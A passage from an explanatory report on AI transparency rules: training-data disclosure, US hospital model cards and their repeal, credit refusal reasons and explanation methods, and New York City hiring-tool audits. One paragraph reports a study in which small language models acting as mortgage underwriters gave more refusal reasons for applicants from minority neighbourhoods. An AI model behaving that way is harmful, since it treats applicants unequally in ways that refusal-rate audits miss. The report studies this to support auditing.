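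The argument is weaker for public web pages. Open Future contends that all the major developers train on essentially the same public data, so their lists of top domains would be nearly identical and reveal no real secrets. It had no published lists to compare, so its claim is an informed guess.

xAI's own conduct also makes its claim less convincing. It has posted a California disclosure that names only broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar ones without apparent difficulty. If the attorney general accepts disclosures this general, xAI will struggle to identify a secret that the law forces it to reveal. xAI has also published European summaries for two models, including Grok 4.5.

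The European form already lets providers withhold the most sensitive information, including the exact mix of sources and the names of licensors and little-known private datasets. A list of heavily crawled public websites would reveal much less, yet in August providers were withholding that too. They may have been more worried about copyright lawsuits than about competitors.

### Looking up a single drawing

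Shen and colleagues divide data disclosure into five levels. The table applies them to the illustrator:

| Level | What the developer provides | A question she could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data | Did the model train on copyrighted images? |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How and from whom the developer got the data | Did the developer pay for any artwork? |
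| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for a particular item | Did the model train on this drawing? |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the dataset | What kinds of drawing does it contain? |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset | Any of these |

She needs level 2a, but both laws require only level 1, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires membership access. Better compliance with either law could give her more information about where to look, but not a yes or no answer.

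Membership access would have its own problems. If a fan reposted her drawing on another site, a search for her domain would miss it, and a search for the exact file might miss a cropped copy. Similarly, a search for exact phrases wouldn't find a translation or a paraphrase. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced passages that did not appear word for word in their training data. So an output that closely resembles her drawing would not prove that the developer had used it. She would also have to trust the developer's answer, because checking it requires access to the data.

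A competitor could abuse a public lookup tool by submitting millions of web addresses and reconstructing much of the dataset from the replies. Requiring users to show that they own a work, and limiting how many they can check, would reduce that risk but require more effort from both users and the tool's operator.

Suing is currently the main way to find out whether a developer trained on a particular work, and few illustrators could afford to do that over one drawing. A US court has allowed copyright owners to inspect a developer's training data, but even answers given under a judge's supervision can be doubtful. In a case against it, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

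### Why the developer chose the data

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a complete list of contents would leave out the most important decisions, because it wouldn't show why a developer included some material and excluded the rest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which they collect first. Research on web crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also objects that documentation written afterwards turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see where the developer could have chosen differently.

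This matters less to the illustrator, who could use a searchable list without knowing the developer's reasons, than to a researcher who wants to know why a model handles a minority language badly. A list might show that the dataset contains few pages in that language, but not whether the crawler missed other pages or a quality filter removed them. If the filter removed them, the developer could fix it.

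The European form covers little of this. Providers must describe the purpose and behaviour of their crawlers and their measures against illegal content, but the section on illegal content expressly excludes how they select data to make a model more capable. Anything further is voluntary. SpeakLeash used an optional comments box to explain that it had based its dataset on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

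## Disclosure rules for predictive tools in US hospitals

A US rule known as HTI-1 required developers of predictive tools inside hospital record systems to provide 31 items of information about each tool. It was much narrower than the training-data laws in the EU and California, which cover models built for almost any purpose. Hospital staff could see the information from the start of 2025. In October 2026 the government decided to abolish the list, partly because it had found no evidence that the information was useful to anyone.

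### Software covered by HTI-1

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for electronic health record systems. These systems hold patients' notes, test results and prescriptions, and many predict which patients will deteriorate or return to hospital. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

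ONC finalised HTI-1 in December 2023. The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions", which learn relationships from training or example data and use them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis in any format. *Healthcare Reform*, a summary from the health technology association Alabama HIMSS, lists alerts, dashboards, patient lists and reminder messages as possible examples. A reminder based on a published guideline, rather than on patterns in data, had a shorter list of required disclosures.

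Developers of record systems had to supply the information for the predictive tools they sold as part of their product. If a hospital built a tool itself or bought one elsewhere, the record system had to have a place to enter the same information, but HTI-1 didn't require anyone to enter it.

The regulation gave access to "a limited set of identified users", which in practice meant staff with the right permissions. Patients and outside researchers had no right to see the information. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did so.

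HTI-1 took effect on 11 March 2024, and developers had to comply by 31 December, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*. On 1 January 2025, the new requirements replaced an older set on decision support.

### The 31 items for a sepsis tool

ONC called the items "source attributes", though many people in healthcare call the list a model card, after the format Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups. The table shows example entries for each group, using an invented tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

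| Group | Items | Entry for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The record-system company built and paid for it; it gives a risk score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards; informs their judgement but doesn't replace it |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for intensive care; less reliable if the last blood test is over 12 hours old |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 210,000 admissions to three city teaching hospitals; 9% of patients aged 80 or over; uses age and sex but not race |
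| Fairness process | 2 | The company compared missed cases by sex and race |
| External validation | 4 | Not available |
| Performance figures | 5 | Sensitivity 80% and positive predictive value 41% at the training hospitals; no figures from elsewhere |
| Monitoring | 4 | Yearly checks at the training hospitals; no local results |
| Updates | 2 | One new version a year |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that the tool flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have sepsis:

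positive predictive value = flagged patients with sepsis ÷ all flagged patients

Suppose a small rural hospital is considering the tool. A third of its patients are over 80, and it usually tests patients' blood once a day. The entry on training data should worry its managers because the tool was trained on data from much younger patients. The caution about old blood tests should also worry them, because it would apply to many of the hospital's patients for half of each day. The blank entry on external validation means that the company has no results from any hospital outside the original three.

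Sepsis is also less common at the rural hospital, where it affects 2% of patients compared with 8% at the training hospitals. The next table shows what this would do to the alerts, assuming that the tool wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis at every hospital:

| Per 10,000 admissions | Training hospitals | Rural hospital, same sensitivity | Rural hospital, lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
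| Patients with sepsis | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 640 | 160 | 120 |
| Missed | 160 | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 920 | 980 | 980 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 14% | 11% |

Even if the tool detects sepsis just as well in the countryside, only one alert in seven will be correct. If the older patients and infrequent blood tests reduce its sensitivity to 60%, nurses will get about eight false alarms for every case the tool catches, and it will miss two in five patients with sepsis. Nurses who get that many false alarms may start to ignore correct alerts.

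The managers could work out most of this from the list, but they would have to ask the company how common the condition was in the test data. None of the 31 items specifically covers that figure, and without it they can't adjust the 41% to their own hospital. HTI-1 also left the choice of performance measures to developers, so a company could report a single overall score for how well its tool ranks patients by risk. And it let developers mark external validation as unavailable, as the invented company did. That was probably better than forcing small developers to run expensive trials, and the missing entry is still a useful warning to hospitals.

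A real sepsis tool had similar problems before HTI-1 existed. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used model from Epic, the largest US record-system company. Among patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It also ranked patients by risk much less accurately than Epic had reported. Epic overhauled the model the following year.

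### The decision to remove the list

ONC later proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes, which had been available for less than a year. It published the proposal in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025.

The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one on decision support. ONC scaled back much of the plan in the final version, released on 26 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes all the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so developers must comply with HTI-1 until then.

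According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the final rule on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA, which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

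The government also supported its 2025 proposal by noting that President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that ONC cited when it finalised HTI-1, and that a new order told agencies to review rules connected with the revoked AI order. But ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before that AI order was issued.

Developers had also complained that HTI-1 applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar tools. This objection seems fair, since a start-up could sell a sepsis tool directly to a hospital without disclosing anything, while a record-system company had to provide 31 items for its own version. Covering both would have been fairer than covering neither, but ONC said it lacked the legal authority to treat all such products alike.

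HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the total of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. That figure covers the whole rule, including changes unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show how much the source attributes cost. Some complaints about cost concerned a different part of HTI-1, which required record systems to support predictive tools using any item in a standard set of patient data. The set included phone numbers, which few predictive tools would need. ONC also proposed to shorten that list, which it could have done while keeping the source attributes.

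### Evidence that anyone opened the list

In the proposal, ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no evidence that the list had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals to find the information valuable when choosing tools.

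Nobody seems to have published a count of how often staff opened the attributes, so the claim is hard to test. ONC based its statement that most clinicians lack the time or training to use them on a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to provide them. Those companies know their customers well, but they had a reason to want the requirement removed. After ONC released the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

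ONC had figures from developers for another requirement in the same proposal. Epic's customers, for example, had used one feature to reconcile 66 million medications with records from elsewhere. But those figures were for 2024, before hospitals could open any source attributes. By December 2025, a hospital might have read about a tool but not yet decided whether to buy it, and a researcher who had started a study in January would probably not have published it yet.

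The predicted benefits were just as speculative. When ONC introduced the source attributes, it estimated that they could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose more accurate sepsis tools. In 2025 it said that these benefits were not appearing, but it had little evidence for that either, because only one of the ten years had passed.

ONC could have answered part of the question with little effort by asking a few large developers how often staff opened the attributes and what job titles those users had. It could also have asked a sample of hospitals whether they consulted the attributes before buying a tool. Low use by busy nurses would matter little if the committees that chose the tools were reading every entry.

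### California's reply

A large majority of the public comments on HTI-5 opposed removing the list, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that its main readers were the people who buy and supervise software, rather than bedside clinicians. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from an association of health information managers, supports this by describing the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. HHS had encouraged the view that the list was for clinicians in 2023, when it promised the information to "clinical users".

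California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered the government's reasons one by one in a letter dated 27 February (California Department of Justice, 2026). He drew on an inquiry into racial bias in hospital algorithms that his office opened in August 2022. Many of the hospitals told investigators that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendors had built the models, and some said that important information was proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

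The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals needed more information, but weaker evidence that HTI-1 provided it, because the letter doesn't mention a hospital that opened the source attributes or changed a decision because of them. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and others, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important. But the respondents were CHAI members, who had already joined a group that promotes responsible AI, and it is easy to support transparency in a survey.

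Bonta's examples show how the right information could prevent harm. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm was less likely to select them. This could happen even if race wasn't an input. HTI-1 required developers to describe their tool's output. A careful reader would have had a good chance of spotting the problem if the description was "predicted cost next year", but not if it was "health risk score".

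The letter also gives an example from the University of California San Francisco, where an algorithm predicted which patients would miss an appointment so that staff could double-book their slots. It led to more double-booking for poor and marginalised patients, who risked a longer wait or a rushed visit if they turned up.

Bonta's best legal point concerns Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the nondiscrimination provision that ONC relied on when it removed the list. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or certain other characteristics as inputs. The source attributes had entries for many of these characteristics. Record-system companies will no longer have a federal duty to tell hospitals about these inputs, although hospitals must still try to identify the tools that use them.

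He also argued that if hospitals found the cards hard to use, ONC should have improved them. A shorter card might have worked better. For the sepsis tool, a buyer could learn most of what matters from a description of the test patients, the share who had sepsis, the tool's sensitivity, the number of false alarms and any results from other hospitals. The remaining items could have stayed available for specialists.

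A better card would still depend on honest reporting. The letter mentions a September 2024 settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products. States can use consumer law to punish such claims after a hospital has relied on them, but a buyer needs to know that the claims are false before then.

### What the FDA publishes about medical devices

ONC's argument that the FDA should handle the safety of algorithms works best for tools that the FDA reviews, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. The FDA usually publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises one of these devices. A review of 1,012 such summaries for AI devices found that they included an average of 3.3 of the 17 items of information it checked for.

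Summaries published after the FDA's 2021 guidelines scored 0.88 points higher on average, which is less than one extra item per device. The guidelines may not have caused the whole increase, since manufacturers were also learning how to test AI during those years.

In October 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators issued *Good Machine Learning Practice*, a set of ten principles. One is that users should have clear information about a device's intended use, its performance for appropriate subgroups, the data used to train and test it, and its known limitations. The principles weren't binding and didn't include a standard form for disclosing this information, so a manufacturer could agree with all ten without changing the summary it published.

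In January 2025 the FDA published much more detailed draft guidance. The agency asked manufacturers to describe a device's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, its performance across groups of patients, its limitations and any plan to monitor it after sale. It included a sample model card and suggested putting this information in the public summary too. FDA guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may choose another approach, but they have reason to take it seriously because the agency decides whether they can sell the device.

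The FDA may have had enough evidence to approve a device with a low score, because its reviewers see confidential test results that never appear in the summary. But a hospital reading that summary can't tell whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like its own.

Nobody appears to have graded HTI-1's source attributes in the same way, so it is unclear whether its compulsory list did better. Only authorised users could see the attributes, which made outside review difficult. If ONC had required developers to publish them, researchers could have compared hundreds of tools, and ONC would have had better evidence for deciding whether to keep the list.

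Many predictive tools in record systems never reach the FDA. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Source attributes could have helped clinicians with that review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's remit, and it won't protect patients from a sepsis tool that performs equally poorly for all of them.

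### Voluntary cards and contracts

Hospitals can still get similar information if developers volunteer it. CHAI publishes a free template, the Applied Model Card, which has fields for a tool's intended use, warnings, known risks and biases, training data, and results for usefulness, fairness and safety. Using one standard card may also save developers time, because they won't have to answer a different questionnaire from every hospital.

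In 2025, CHAI introduced its cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and the University of Texas, according to Bonta's letter. These are large organisations, but the US has several hundred health systems. The figure doesn't show how many tools have a completed card, or whether anyone rejected a tool after reading one. ONC said the same evidence was missing for the compulsory version.

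*HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to keep providing transparency documents. Because so many hospitals use Epic's systems, this could preserve much of the information that HTI-1 required. But Epic could later shorten the documents or stop updating them, and smaller developers have made no such promise as a group.

Hospitals could make these promises enforceable by writing the 31 items into their purchase contracts and requiring new answers with each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but the rural hospital has much less bargaining power. Hospitals in California's inquiry had already found vendors unwilling to share details they considered proprietary.

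Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override a tool. Such records can be revealing, as in a Medicare pilot called WISeR, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The figures became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

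A hospital could also test the sepsis tool before using it, by running it in the background with its alerts hidden and then checking which patients developed sepsis. This works well for a large hospital. The rural hospital might admit 3,000 patients a year, of whom about 60 would develop sepsis, so a three-month trial would include only about 15 cases. If the tool caught nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%, so the managers wouldn't know whether they were buying a good tool or a very poor one.

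Small hospitals could pool their results, but they would need to agree on a definition of sepsis, run the same version of the tool and find someone to do the analysis. The developer already has customers of every size, so it could much more easily run the test once and send them all the results.

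## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, US lenders have had to tell the people they turn down why. This information goes to the person affected, whereas HTI-1 gave hospital staff information about predictive tools that patients had no right to see. Regulation B contains the detailed rules for lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on them. Lenders must give reasons whether they rely on a loan officer's judgment, a points table or a neural network.

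*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies two purposes behind the duty to explain credit refusals. Lenders who must explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct errors or improve their chances next time, but a false reason defeats both purposes.

### What the notice must say

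The legal term for the letter is "adverse action notice". Lenders must also send one after some unfavourable changes to an existing account, or after refusing to raise a credit limit. Once an application is complete, they have 30 days to send the notice. A lender can give its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022).

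The reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, as quoted on the compliance forum BankersOnline, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, goes into more detail:

- The lender chooses how many reasons to give, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".
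- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. A lender whose system marks down old cars has to say "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
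- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.
- If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample forms. One has a section headed "Principal Reason(s)", and the lender must always complete that section. A lender that uses the forms properly meets the requirement to state its reasons.

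A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if one is the number of recent credit checks). According to the commentary, these factors don't count as the reasons for refusal, so one letter can contain two different lists, which may confuse the reader.

These instructions are still far more precise than the OECD's call for "meaningful information", and they answer most of the five questions about the letting agency's notices.

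### Finding the reasons in a score

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to derive reasons from a score. A lender can cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

Take an invented lender with a four-factor scorecard and a pass mark of 180. An applicant for a car loan scores 130.

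| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 49 | 29 | 50 | 30 |
| Record of paying on time | 45 | 61 | 16 | 78 | 33 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 44 | 14 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 32 | None | 34 | None |
| Total | 130 | 182 | 52 | 206 | 76 |

When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, her main problem is how much of her credit limit she uses, followed by her payment record and the length of her credit history. When she is compared with all applicants, her payment record becomes the main problem. People who barely pass often have a few late payments too, so hers stand out less among them. Her time in her job can't be a reason in either comparison, because she scored above average on it.

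This notice would probably name the same three factors under either method. But a scorecard with 15 factors might produce eight or nine shortfalls, and a lender that stops at four could leave out a factor that the other method would include. The commentary allows both methods, and any other that produces "substantially similar" results. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

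### When factors work together

On a scorecard, an answer gets the same points whatever else is in the application, so the lender can compare factors one at a time. Many machine-learning models don't assign fixed points, so the lender has none to subtract. For example, a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, might lower the score for heavy card use if the applicant has a two-year credit history but barely change it if the history is 20 years long.

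Shapley values are a common solution. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the players who produced it. For a credit decision, software starts with the details of an approved applicant, called the reference. It replaces them with the rejected applicant's details, one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement raises the predicted risk. A factor's effect can depend on which others have already changed, so the software repeats this for every possible order and averages each factor's effect. These averages add up exactly to the difference in predicted risk between the two applicants.

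In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a version of this method for adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for their version.

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example of how the method can mislead an applicant. They measure risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a higher number means more risk. Missed payments add 3 to an applicant's risk and recent credit checks add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy card use add a total of 4, but only when both are present.

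| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk if only this factor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |

Card use comes after credit history in 12 of the 24 possible orders of the four factors. It gets the whole 4 in those orders and nothing in the rest, so its average is 2. A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and credit checks, even though correcting the card-use figure alone would reduce the applicant's risk more than correcting either of those. If the card-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

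Changing one factor at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose the model applies a single penalty if an applicant has either or both of two problems, and she has both. Fixing one would leave the penalty in place, so this method would identify neither as a reason for refusal. A lender could run both methods and name the factors that rank high on either, as long as the list stays short. In the example above, all four factors would fit.

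### How often the main reason changes

Even lenders that agree to use Shapley values have to choose a reference applicant for comparison. Nair and colleagues illustrated their method with a strong one, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the cut-off, because a rejected applicant wants to know what separated her from approval, which doesn't require an excellent record.

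The leading reason for a refusal can still depend on which narrowly approved applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and trained a gradient-boosted model that declined the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They first chose the 50 at random, then chose those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants.

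Errors in the model mattered much less. Sudjianto and Burakov had written the formula for the true risk themselves, so they could compare the model's reasons with the correct ones. The leading reason was the same for 93.2% of applicants.

In their most striking case, the applicant was using 53% of his or her credit limit and had one account at least 90 days overdue:

| | 50 chosen at random | 50 most similar |
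|---|---|---|
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| People with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |

The applicant's card use was average compared with the random group, but the missed payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, so card borrowing became the main reason in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was so large. All the records were simulated, so the 32% may not hold for real lenders. The random group seems closer to the commentary's first method, so a lender that used similar applicants might struggle to call its results "substantially similar" if a third of its leading reasons were different.

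Explanation methods also often disagree outside simulations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

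The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven factors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because these had 20 factors. It was also about the same or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, a simpler type of model. Four of the six methods don't work on tree-based models like Sudjianto and Burakov's, so lenders using such models would have fewer to choose from.

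Reasons can also differ unfairly between groups. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small language models as mortgage underwriters, using pairs of applications that placed the same applicant in a mostly minority or a mostly white neighbourhood. When a model refused both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority one. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but in New York it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 2.56 for the matched white ones. An auditor who checked only refusal rates would have missed this difference, which is a good argument for auditing the reasons as well. The experiment doesn't show that any lender makes decisions this way.

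### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies in full even when they use complex algorithms that are hard to explain. On this view, a lender that can't work out why its model refused someone shouldn't use that model to refuse people.

A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that ticked the nearest reason on the sample form. According to the circular, as reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a lender breaks the law if the reasons it gives are too broad or vague for the applicant to learn the specific, principal ones. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the sample form's "insufficient credit references".

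Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day and described the withdrawal in its notice as "not necessarily final", as quoted by the law firm Venable in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

The underlying duty remains, unlike the list of source attributes for hospital tools. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal didn't affect the Act or the official commentary. In April 2026 the CFPB removed a different part of Regulation B, the "effects test", which covered lending practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent. The CFPB kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race.

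A lender that invents a reason is therefore still breaking the law. The withdrawal probably matters more when a lender gives a vague reason, because lenders can point to the sample forms, and the official guidance against using them carelessly is no longer in force. The bank-references example still applies because it comes from Regulation B itself. The National Consumer Law Center has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC (2025)).

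### What an applicant can do next

The car-loan applicant might receive a notice listing "proportion of credit limit in use", "payment record" and "length of credit history". She could probably guess that her card balance was too high. But the notice doesn't have to include the balance the lender saw, so if a credit bureau had recorded $8,500 instead of $850, she would have to request her credit report to find out. "Length of residence" is harder to interpret because it doesn't indicate whether her stay was too short. Neither Regulation B nor the commentary requires lenders to test whether applicants understand their notices.

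*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes the notices as part of a broader framework that lets people act on decisions based on inaccurate data. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), if a report from an outside company contributed to the refusal, the lender must name that company. An applicant's rights over a record of late rent, for example, depend on how the lender obtained it.

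Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). With that data, the applicant would see the incorrect $8,500 figure herself. But there could be hundreds of entries, so she would still need the federal notice to know where to look first.

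### If the balance had been lower

Counterfactual explanations, such as telling the rental applicant that she would have come ninth without the €640 debt, suit credit well because people who are refused a loan often want to apply again.

Suppose the invented scorecard gives 75 points to anyone using less than 30% of their credit limit. The applicant owes $8,500 on a $10,000 limit, which earned her 20 points. A balance below $3,000 would have raised her score to 185, enough to pass, so the lender could write, "We would have approved your application if your card balance had been below $3,000." This is much more useful to her than "proportion of credit limit in use", and it would let her immediately spot a mistake in the recorded balance.

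But there is usually more than one such change, and the lender has to choose which to mention. A perfect payment record would also have taken her to 185 if it earns 100 points, but she can't undo a late payment. She could persuade her card company to raise her limit to $30,000, which would bring her below 30% without repaying anything. If she paid off the card with a new loan, she might lose more than five points for credit history because of the new account, and the lender would refuse her again.

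Complex models can produce stranger advice. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, people with very new credit histories, no serious missed payments and low card use could reduce their predicted risk by borrowing more. They built this pattern in to test their methods, but a real model could learn a similar pattern from its data. A lender should check its advice for this problem before sending it to anyone.

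A counterfactual also can't replace the principal reasons. An applicant who missed the pass mark by two points might have passed with another year in her job, even if heavy card use lowered her score by 30 points. Telling her only about the job would omit the factor that lowered her score the most, and Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to leave out a principal reason.

The applicant may also read the explanation as a promise. Repaying $5,500 could take her a year, and by then the lender might have raised the pass mark to 190 or replaced the model. A lender could keep the offer open until a stated date, provided nothing else in her application got worse.

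## Bias audits and notices for hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use AI to screen job applicants to publish statistics on how the software treats people of different sexes and races. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers must also tell applicants that they use the software, but they don't have to tell a rejected applicant why it gave her a low score. US lenders, by contrast, must tell rejected borrowers why they were refused.

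### Tools and duties

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, but only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The law does not cover software that only transcribes interviews.

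An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.
- **Summary.** The employer must post the results on the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data.
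- **Notice.** Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' warning. The employer can put the notice on its website or in the job advert, or send it by post or email.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. The rule states that employers don't have to offer one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the request as a right to "opt out". Other laws may require an alternative, for example for a disabled applicant.

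The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. Employers can incur it for failing to publish an audit, but not for publishing one with poor results, because the law sets no minimum standard for them.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

Take an invented supermarket chain whose program chooses which applicants to interview:

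| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 150 | 57 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black | 300 | 102 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Native American | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Unknown | 100 | Need not publish | Need not publish | None |

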